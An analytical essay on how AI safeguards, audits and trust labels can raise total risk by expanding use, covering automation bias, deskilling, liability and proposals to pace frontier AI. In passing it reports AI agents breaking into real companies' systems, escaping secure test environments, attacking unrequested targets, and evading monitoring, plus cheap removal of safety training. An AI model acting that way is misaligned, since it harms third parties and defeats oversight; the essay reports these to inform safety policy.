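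Sometimes the evidence covers one danger and people forget the others. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that no longer gives advice on using viruses as weapons but still helps with other pathogens. A less hypothetical example is the gap between the versions that companies sell and the ones they use internally. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies often run without the public version's safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that published evaluations may not have been "representative" of where companies used the models. Anthropic's public test results for Fable 5, for instance, could have been correct without showing how safe a less restricted model was on the company's own computers.

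Finally, a company may do safety work mainly for show. Guest and colleagues call this safety-washing, after greenwashing, and note that it can help a company avoid regulation or a boycott. Kroll and colleagues go further and count audits and documentation that focus on the model among the AI field's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". In their view, safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so good test results for one component can't show that the system is safe.

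Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. Even in a sincere audit, the auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its procedure without anyone knowing how much the procedure reduces the danger.

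Guest and colleagues nevertheless recommend outside auditors as a remedy, partly because auditors have less incentive than developers to conclude that a system is safe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models between February and July. On misalignment, it argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known faults would probably do little harm, and that severe unknown faults were very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other defences would probably limit the damage from many of the faults that remained. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

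Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

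The review is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about their successors. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, that reason weakens as models become more capable. A company that took the "low" rating as a reason to build the next model would be making a mistake similar to the one Athens made with its overflowing reservoir, because the next model might change the fact that the company was relying on.

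An honest audit can create false confidence if its short verdict reaches more people than the reasons for it. For example, a customer or investor may hear that an independent group agrees the risk is low but never hear why.

The auditors' access also limited what they could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find flaws in an argument, but it is unlikely to find a problem that the company missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

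On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR evaluators' risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators near-employee access* (Akinai, 2026).

A larger review followed in November, covering the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

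Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgement. Anthropic still had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the public can now rely on METR's judgement where it previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

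Outside scrutiny has also led a company to find a failure that its own search had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. The company noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside auditor that had not yet read any of the evidence. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

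METR's criticism has also affected Anthropic's written claims. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low", and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The audit raised perceived risk, or at least made it harder for the company to sound so sure.

### Evaluations that slow a company down

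Without evaluations, companies would still decide whether to release their models, but with more guesswork. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), METR's president, similarly thought it critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done as concern about AI rose.

Some worrying findings have clearly delayed or limited a product. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview after assessing what the model could do. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed a model, citing a safety review, and said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from another secure test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

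Most of OpenAI's restraint followed accidents rather than poor scores on planned tests. But people discovered those accidents partly by testing the models and examining the records, so evaluations and incidents are not clearly separate.

Companies may also have had other reasons for waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of safety measures that cost the company a lot of money, including the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

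A bad result is more likely to change what a company does if the company has promised in advance how it will respond. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the latest version of its safety policy drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change leaves more to executives' judgment after a bad result.

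The public record can't show whether evaluations delay releases more often than they bring them forward. A company has good reason to announce that it held a model back for safety, but if it releases a model two months early because of a clean evaluation result, the public sees only the release.

### Labels, names and trust seals

Customers rarely read a 186-page report. They are more likely to see a label, a certificate or a sentence in an advertisement.

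In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, chosen to match the census. A label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, for both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about performance.

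This supports the claim that perceived safety leads to wider use, but the evidence is limited. People rated imaginary situations, and saying in a survey that they would use a system is weak evidence that they would use it every day. The larger effect in high-stakes situations is more troubling, because a mistaken label would do the most damage there.

*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a preregistered online experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system. They did increase trust among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. A certificate from a respected body could therefore increase trust considerably, regardless of how good its tests are, while one from an unknown auditor may have little effect on trust.

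Even a product's name can work as a safety claim. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. Of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with at most 33% for each of the other four systems. Tesla's instructions told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

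When a certificate is easy to get, the websites that hold it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. In the early 2000s many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from a service that tested sites for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. He found that 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it, so a visitor who relied on the seal would have run about twice the risk of one who picked sites without it.

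Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. The seal attracted sites that were already bad, without necessarily making them worse, and may have sent them more visitors, though Edelman did not measure how many. A rival programme, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements, and its seal was a modest sign of trustworthiness. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised to make.

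Unlike these websites, the leading AI developers are few and closely watched. The pattern seems more likely among the thousands of smaller companies that sell products built on those developers' models, and whose customers have little else to judge them by.

### Assurance as a policy for adoption

The British government promotes audits and certificates partly to increase the use of AI. It calls these services AI assurance, which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies supplying such services in the UK and estimated that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) presents independent assurance as a way to build the confidence that businesses and the public need before they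 adopt AI, and announces an £11 million innovation fund.

The policy thus aims to produce the sequence described in the argument's second, third and fourth premises, in which lower perceived risk leads to wider adoption. The planners of the New Orleans levees likewise counted new construction as a benefit.

If hospitals are avoiding a good diagnostic system because they can't tell it from a bad one, an accurate test helps patients. Total errors might even fall as the system spreads, because it replaces people who make more of them. The danger is that certificates may raise confidence in good and bad systems alike. The government recognises this problem, and the roadmap includes plans for a professional code and better skills because the quality of assurance services is uneven.

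### Checking less as systems improve

The strict reservoir effect comes from dependence, not from wider use alone. People who depend on an AI system may stop checking its work, which makes them more vulnerable while it is running. They may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, which makes them more vulnerable when it is unavailable.

Psychologists studied the loss of vigilance long before modern AI. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to perform simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% of them when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant.

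The share of failures that people missed rose from 18% to 67%, or about 3.7-fold. If lost attention raised the share by as much when a company replaced an erratic system with a steady one, the new system would have to make less than about 27% as many errors as the old one to leave fewer uncorrected. Many improvements in AI reduce errors by more than that, so complacency alone doesn't show that a better system is more dangerous.

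A smaller difference in quality did backfire in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. The experiment assigned the AIs at random, so it is good evidence that the better AI caused the carelessness. However, recruiters paid for a short task may care less about mistakes than an employer who has to work with the person hired.

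Experience protects people only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
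| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

A human reviewer is therefore a much weaker backup than the reviewer's unaided skill suggests. A company will underestimate an AI system's risk if it multiplies the system's error rate by the rate at which unaided experts miss such errors, because experts reviewing the system's output tend to make the same errors it does.

### Skills that fade or never form

The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI highlighted possible growths, but doctors still performed many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three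 months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors working without AI found adenomas in six percentage points fewer patients than before they began relying on it, a relative fall of about a fifth. The reservoir effect predicts this kind of decline, in which the backup gets worse after people have relied on the main supply.

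The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because nobody assigned the centres or the periods at random. One rival explanation is that the doctors were busier, since the table shows that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have differed. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive, and attention could return faster than a lost skill.

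Even if doctors find fewer growths without AI after getting used to it, the loss could be worth accepting if they find more with it. Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials in 2023 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.0% of examinations with AI and 35.9% without it. If a clinic's detection rate rose by these 8.1 points in examinations with AI and fell by 6 points in those without it, its overall rate would improve as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. In the Polish centres, however, doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had without it before it was introduced. The trials may also overstate AI's benefit if the same doctors worked with and without it, since using AI might already have worsened their unaided performance.

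Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than that group on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of simply giving the answer largely avoided this loss.

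Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment was small and the quiz came right after the task, so the results don't show what happens over a career.

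None of these studies measured the damage from an actual failure. That would require comparing two similar organisations that lost the same AI system, only one of which had relied on it for years. Fable 5's 19-day suspension offered some opportunity to study such a loss, but its users had only had three days to become dependent on it, and older models were still available. If a model that hospitals or software companies had used for several years disappeared as suddenly, all of them would need their old skills in the same week.

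## Conditions that make the paradox likely, and measures that prevent it

The argument's fifth premise, that growth outweighs the fall in risk per use, has the least direct evidence. Nobody has published a count of the harm from an AI system with and without a safeguard. But the water, flood and road cases suggest when this outcome is likely. Eight conditions favour it:

1. Fear of harm was the main limit on use.
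2. Many people were waiting to use the system.
3. Nothing else limits exposure.
4. The people who decide on deployment do not bear the whole loss.
5. The safeguard is easy to see, and people overrate it.
6. When protection fails, it fails for everyone at once.
7. People come to depend on the system and lose their fallbacks.
8. Use expands faster than anyone can correct a mistake, or is hard to reverse.

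A safeguard can meet most of these conditions and still lower total risk if it makes each use much safer.

### What was limiting use

A safeguard increases use only if fear of harm was limiting it. Lack of water limited irrigation on the Lachlan, so a larger dam led to more irrigation, but lack of water wasn't keeping people away from Sydney. AI products differ in the same way. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its capabilities, so better classifiers could allow models of that class to be released to everyone. Few people avoid spell-checkers out of fear, so a safer one would gain few users.

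The number of people waiting then determines how far use can grow. New Orleans had almost run out of dry land when Congress approved the eastern levees, so builders were ready to move in. A levee around a marsh that nobody wanted would have changed very little. Demand for the most capable general-purpose models is large, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected more demand than it could serve. A safeguard on a model that predicts wheat diseases might add only a few thousand users, even if it reassured every worried plant scientist.

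Other limits can stop the growth. Dade County's urban boundary kept builders out of wetlands they wanted to drain, and a poor financial return stopped the latest plan to enlarge Wyangala Dam. For AI, the limits include price, computing capacity, the law and customers' own rules. Some of these limits don't last. The price of Fable fell by a fifth between June and November 2026, and a developer that is short of computing capacity will try to get more.

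### Who decides, and what they believe

The dangerous valley exists because a developer can profit from a release that harms everyone else. In Natomas, too, some people gained while others were left with the risk. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that measurable safety improvements from AI often come with new harms, sometimes to different people. For example, a data centre that makes one workplace more productive may contribute to a shortage of drinking water nearby. Some harms also appear later than the benefits. A self-driving car may be safer per mile from its first day, while any increase in the miles people travel takes years to show.

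This condition is weaker for the largest disasters, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer too. It is strongest for harms such as fraud and theft, which can ruin a stranger while barely affecting the company's revenue.

Overrating a safeguard makes the outcome worse because people then expand use further than the real gain allows. Suppose a company believes its filter cuts risk per use 20-fold and lets use grow tenfold, expecting total risk to halve. If the filter cuts risk only fivefold, total risk doubles. Visibility matters because, as Hedlund argued, people respond only to protection they know about. Residents can see a levee but not the water seeping under it. Most users notice a classifier only when it blocks them, but executives, regulators and large customers, who make the decisions about deployment, see the published test results.

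### Failure, dependence and repair

AI systems can fail one at a time, as car brakes do, or all at once, as when a breached levee floods everyone behind it. A model that misreads an invoice harms one customer, but a universal jailbreak works for everyone who learns it, and a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of companies on the same day. Each failure also does more damage when many happen together.

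Dependence adds to the damage even if use has stopped growing. The farmers who replaced wheat with fruit trees could not skip a year of watering, and the studies of skill loss suggest that some AI users would also struggle without it. Dependence also makes correction harder. Each year that hospitals rely on a model, switching it off becomes more disruptive, and more people will argue against doing so.

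The last condition concerns how fast growth is compared with how fast political institutions respond. Las Vegas took about half a century to grow roughly fifteenfold, while the number of Claude in Chrome users grew 21,000-fold in 15 months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He says that models that could hardly program four years earlier now write most of the leading developers' software.

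Correction takes time because somebody has to notice the fault, decide what to do and repair it. A developer can repair a classifier in days, but noticing the fault may take much longer. Anthropic's models broke into a real company's system in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find the transcripts until August. Some expansion can't be undone. Houses behind a levee stay there for decades, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

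### A classifier and a certificate

Suppose one company runs a model on its own servers and adds a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Another publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and an auditor certifies the model as safe. Anyone can download these weights, run them without the company's knowledge and train them further.

| Condition | Classifier on a hosted model | Certificate for a downloadable model |
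|---|---|---|
| Fear was limiting use | Yes, if the developer was withholding the model | Partly; cautious companies may have been waiting, but criminals were not |
| Many people were waiting | Yes, for a leading model | Varies; free access adds to demand |
| Nothing else limits exposure | No; the developer controls prices, accounts and capacity | Nearly; users need only suitable hardware |
| Deciders escape part of the loss | Yes | Yes, and victims may be unable to trace the copy that harmed them |
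| People can see and overrate the safeguard | Sometimes | More likely, since the certificate works only by changing beliefs |
| Protection fails for everyone at once | Yes, but one repair protects every user | Yes, and each user has to install the repair |
| Dependence grows | Yes, and the developer can cut everyone off | Yes, but users keep a working copy |
| Correction is slow or impossible | Usually no | Yes |

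The certificate is more likely than the classifier to increase total risk, mainly because it doesn't make any use safer. If it leads to 20% more use, total risk rises by about 20%. If the classifier cuts risk per use 20-fold, use has to grow 20-fold to cancel the gain.

A failure also lasts longer when users keep their own copies of a model. Suppose somebody discovers a new way to misuse both companies' models, causing 100 harms a month with each. If the first company repairs its classifier in ten days, there are about 33 harms. The second company can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it. If half the harmful use continues with old copies, it causes 600 harms in a year.

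Users can also remove safeguards from a downloaded model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that they could undo the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A certificate issued for the original model doesn't apply to the altered copy, even if it was accurate. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, so a certificate based on that method would deserve more confidence.

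The timing of the certificate matters as much as its quality. If the weights are already public, criminals are using them with or without a certificate, so it mostly adds careful users, and with them more accidents and dependence. The certificate would do far more harm if it led a company to publish a dangerous model.

This ranking assumes the two models are about equally capable. A classifier that leads to the public release of a much more powerful model could add more total risk than a certificate for a weak one. An audit can also reduce risk if the company fixes the faults it finds before publishing, or if buyers choose the certified model over a more dangerous one.

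### Where the comparison with water breaks

The supply–demand cycle has no exact counterpart in AI safeguards, because one person's question to a model doesn't weaken the classifier for the next person, whereas water runs out as people use it. Computing power is scarce, which limits use for a time, but a shortage makes a model slow or expensive without making it more dangerous.

Human attention is a closer match for the water in a reservoir, because growth in use can exhaust it. Suppose a company's safety team can investigate 10,000 alerts a day, and one use in 1,000 triggers an alert. The team can keep up with 10 million uses a day. At 50 million uses a day there are 50,000 alerts, and the team can investigate only a fifth of them.

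A dam takes decades to plan, fill and replace, while a developer can retrain a classifier in days. This speed is the best reason to expect AI safeguards to avoid the worst outcomes seen with reservoirs. But a company can loosen a classifier just as quickly, and users arrive much faster than settlers did.

Attackers study a safeguard, share what they learn and try again, and they have more reason to do so when the model is popular. Floods don't adapt in this way, so although a levee can raise the water level, it doesn't make a once-in-a-century flood more likely. Engineers can estimate rare floods from old records, but attackers' success rate last year may be a poor guide to next year's.

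If rivals release models without safeguards, a safer model can reduce total harm by drawing users away from them, even if total use grows. Suppose people use an unprotected model a million times a year, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, for a total of 100 harms. A safer model with a 1 in 200,000 chance then attracts all that use and adds 10 million new uses a year. Harms fall to 55 a year, although use has grown elevenfold. A government that builds a dam rarely faces such competition, because no one else can build on the same stretch of river.

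### Zoning, demand management and preparation

Zoning limits how much exposure can grow behind a protection, so the fourth premise no longer holds. The contrast between Miami and New Orleans and the slower growth inside the official American flood plain both support this, but neither comparison rules out other causes.

A related policy provides better evidence. In 1982 the United States withdrew federal flood insurance, disaster aid and infrastructure money from designated stretches of its coast, but building there remained legal. In *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (2024), Hannah Druckenmiller and colleagues compared these areas with similar ones elsewhere. They found less development and lower flood damage in the designated areas, but more building next to them. Such a policy hurts landowners who wanted to build and people looking for homes. The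 growth nearby is also a warning that limiting one place or product can move the exposure to another.

Demand management is meant to reduce how much water people need, so it also acts on the fourth premise. *Water shortage due to storage?* recommends relying less on dams and more on conservation. Utrecht University gives efficient drip irrigation as an example, but in the Murray–Darling Basin better equipment led farmers to irrigate more land.

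Las Vegas, the earlier example of the supply–demand cycle, also shows that conservation can work on a large scale. The regional water authority paid owners to replace grass with desert plants and restricted garden watering. In 2023 the region took less water from the Colorado River than in 2002, although it had gained about 750,000 people. The authority focused on gardens because treated water from sinks and showers flows back to Lake Mead, while water used on lawns is lost. The drawback, which planners call demand hardening, is that households that have already removed their lawns have little left to save in the next severe drought.

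Preparation makes the fifth premise false by reducing damage when protection fails. After the 2002 Elbe flood, Heidi Kreibich and colleagues interviewed German households for *Flood Loss Reduction of Private Households Due to Building Precautionary Measures* (2005). Households that kept valuable things off the floors most likely to flood had about 46% less damage to buildings and 48% less to contents, relative to value. These households may also have differed from others in other ways, but the size of the reduction suggests that simple precautions help.

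Preparation works less well for events beyond anyone's experience. *The Challenge of Unprecedented Floods and Droughts in Risk Management* (Kreibich et al., 2022) compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area. Risk management generally reduced the damage from the second event, but it was less effective when that event was more extreme than any the area had faced before. This is discouraging for AI, where the failures that matter most would be unprecedented.

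An AI equivalent would be for a hospital to have its doctors regularly work without the AI system, or for a company to keep an older method running. Both practices cost money every year and seem wasteful until the AI system fails.

### Release in stages

A staged release gives a small group access to a system first and expands access only if the results are good. This slows the growth described in the fourth premise and gives people a chance to correct the false beliefs described in the second.

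OpenAI tried this with the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the last stage, two students published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI gained nine months to look for misuse, but it couldn't have withdrawn a version after publishing it or stopped others from moving faster. Anthropic's browser agent fits the method better because Anthropic could have shut down the pilot at any time.

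A small early release provides little evidence about rare harms. If a trial produces no harm, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 divided by the number of uses. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 uses therefore takes about 600,000 harmless uses. A trial with 1,000 uses could miss a fault that would harm thousands of people after a full release. Pilot users also differ from the public, and criminals may keep any weaknesses they find secret until the general release.

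A staged release works better if the developer decides beforehand what harm to users, as well as what test results, would stop the expansion. The stages also make honest users wait longer for a useful product, and some may go to a rival instead.

### Limits on total risk

A limit on total risk breaks the fifth premise directly. In the formula R = N × p × L, the developer or regulator sets the highest acceptable R and works out how many uses it allows:

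N = R / (p × L)

Suppose the limit is 100 units of expected damage a year, each use has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing harm, and each harm does 1 unit of damage. The limit then allows 20 million uses a year. If a new model can do twice the damage per harm, the limit allows 10 million. If careful testers can establish only that the original model's chance of harm is below 1 in 50,000, a cautious regulator would allow 5 million. Better measurement would let more people use the model, which gives the developer a reason to pay for that measurement.

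A limit on total risk is hard to apply because nobody can estimate p and L well for the worst harms. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should use limits on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without safeguards, but should not rely mainly on such limits for individual decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. An average can also hide a small chance of an enormous loss, so a limit on total risk would need a separate rule for catastrophes.

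The limit also has to cover every company and every way of using its models. If five companies each stay below 100 units, the public may still face nearly 500. In 1995, governments in the Murray–Darling Basin capped the water that users could take from the rivers but not from underground, and irrigators then pumped more groundwater. A limit on one company's chatbot could similarly shift use to the company's programming interface or to a competitor.

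Limits on use prevent some people from using a system that would have helped them. Someone also has to decide whether the permitted uses go to hospitals, to the highest bidder or to whoever applies first.

### Licensing, liability and withdrawal

Under the licensing system that Guest and colleagues describe, a regulator could block a deployment that poses more risk than society is willing to accept. The fourth premise would then no longer hold, because the developer's own confidence would not be enough to expand use. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, a regulator could remove the valley by refusing to license any deployment with a risk above 1%, if it could tell a 5% risk from a 0.5% one.

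A licensing office with fewer experts than the companies it licenses may approve whatever they submit, or delay everything. Large companies can afford the paperwork better than small ones. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a standard slightly below what companies already achieve can make products less safe.

Liability works through the third and fourth premises by making the developer fear more of the harm it causes. Its effect on total risk depends on the liability rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

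In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell explained that a company that pays only when it is careless has a reason to be careful each time it acts, but no reason to limit how often it acts. Suppose a careful developer's model still causes 100 harms in 20 million uses. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays for none of them, so it can double the number of uses and add 100 more harms without paying for those either. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took care, would give the developer a reason to reduce both the chance of harm per use (p) and the number of uses (N). But it could also discourage useful products, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

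Guest and colleagues also advise keeping the ability to change or withdraw a deployment if serious problems emerge. Withdrawal limits how long a failure lasts, so the fifth premise no longer holds. The June 2026 suspension showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users. A company cannot withdraw published weights, so Guest and colleagues suggest limits on openly releasing the most powerful models, and strong security to prevent the theft of unpublished weights.

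Those limits have a downside, since open weights let researchers study a model and let users keep it if the developer stops offering it. The power to withdraw a model also becomes harder to use as people depend on it more. Hospitals and power companies would need a tested alternative, because without one a regulator might hesitate to switch off a dangerous model when the shutdown would hurt people.

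### Proposals to slow development

Limiting the pace of AI development addresses the part of the fourth premise about more capable models. It also makes the fifth premise less likely to hold, because it gives safety research time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety research lets firms advance safely at half their top speed, a speed limit at that level would keep them out of the danger zone altogether. However, a pace limit does not restrict how many people use a model already on sale.

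Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slowdown in September. Two things had changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

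The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

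Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

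OpenAI's proposal is to limit capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, suggests shared safety standards based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers would agree on limits that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

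Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed with a broader proposal, according to ifeng's *After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for the brakes on AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. They called for a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the cap would rise as confidence in safety grew. Companies would also have to show suitable safeguards at each new level of capability. Safeguards would then come close to causing the release of more powerful AI, since each improvement in safety would allow it. The effect on total risk would depend on how much safety the proposal required at each step. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the rule.

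### Criticism of the proposals

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He compares AI developers to someone who is driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and needs to stop. In this analogy, the September essay seemed to propose slowing to 50 km/h, and the November essay to 85 km/h.

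The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI improves itself quickly. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

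Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but has a different objection to its measure. Perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. ifeng's *OpenAI proposes a "speed limit sign" for AI, and Anthropic responds* (2026) gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, another form of perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

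Kaplan also worries that companies would move their effort into reinforcement learning, much as irrigators turned to groundwater. He thinks this stage may carry a greater risk of misalignment, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that how much development work AI does, and how well people can monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as a model's performance.

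Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

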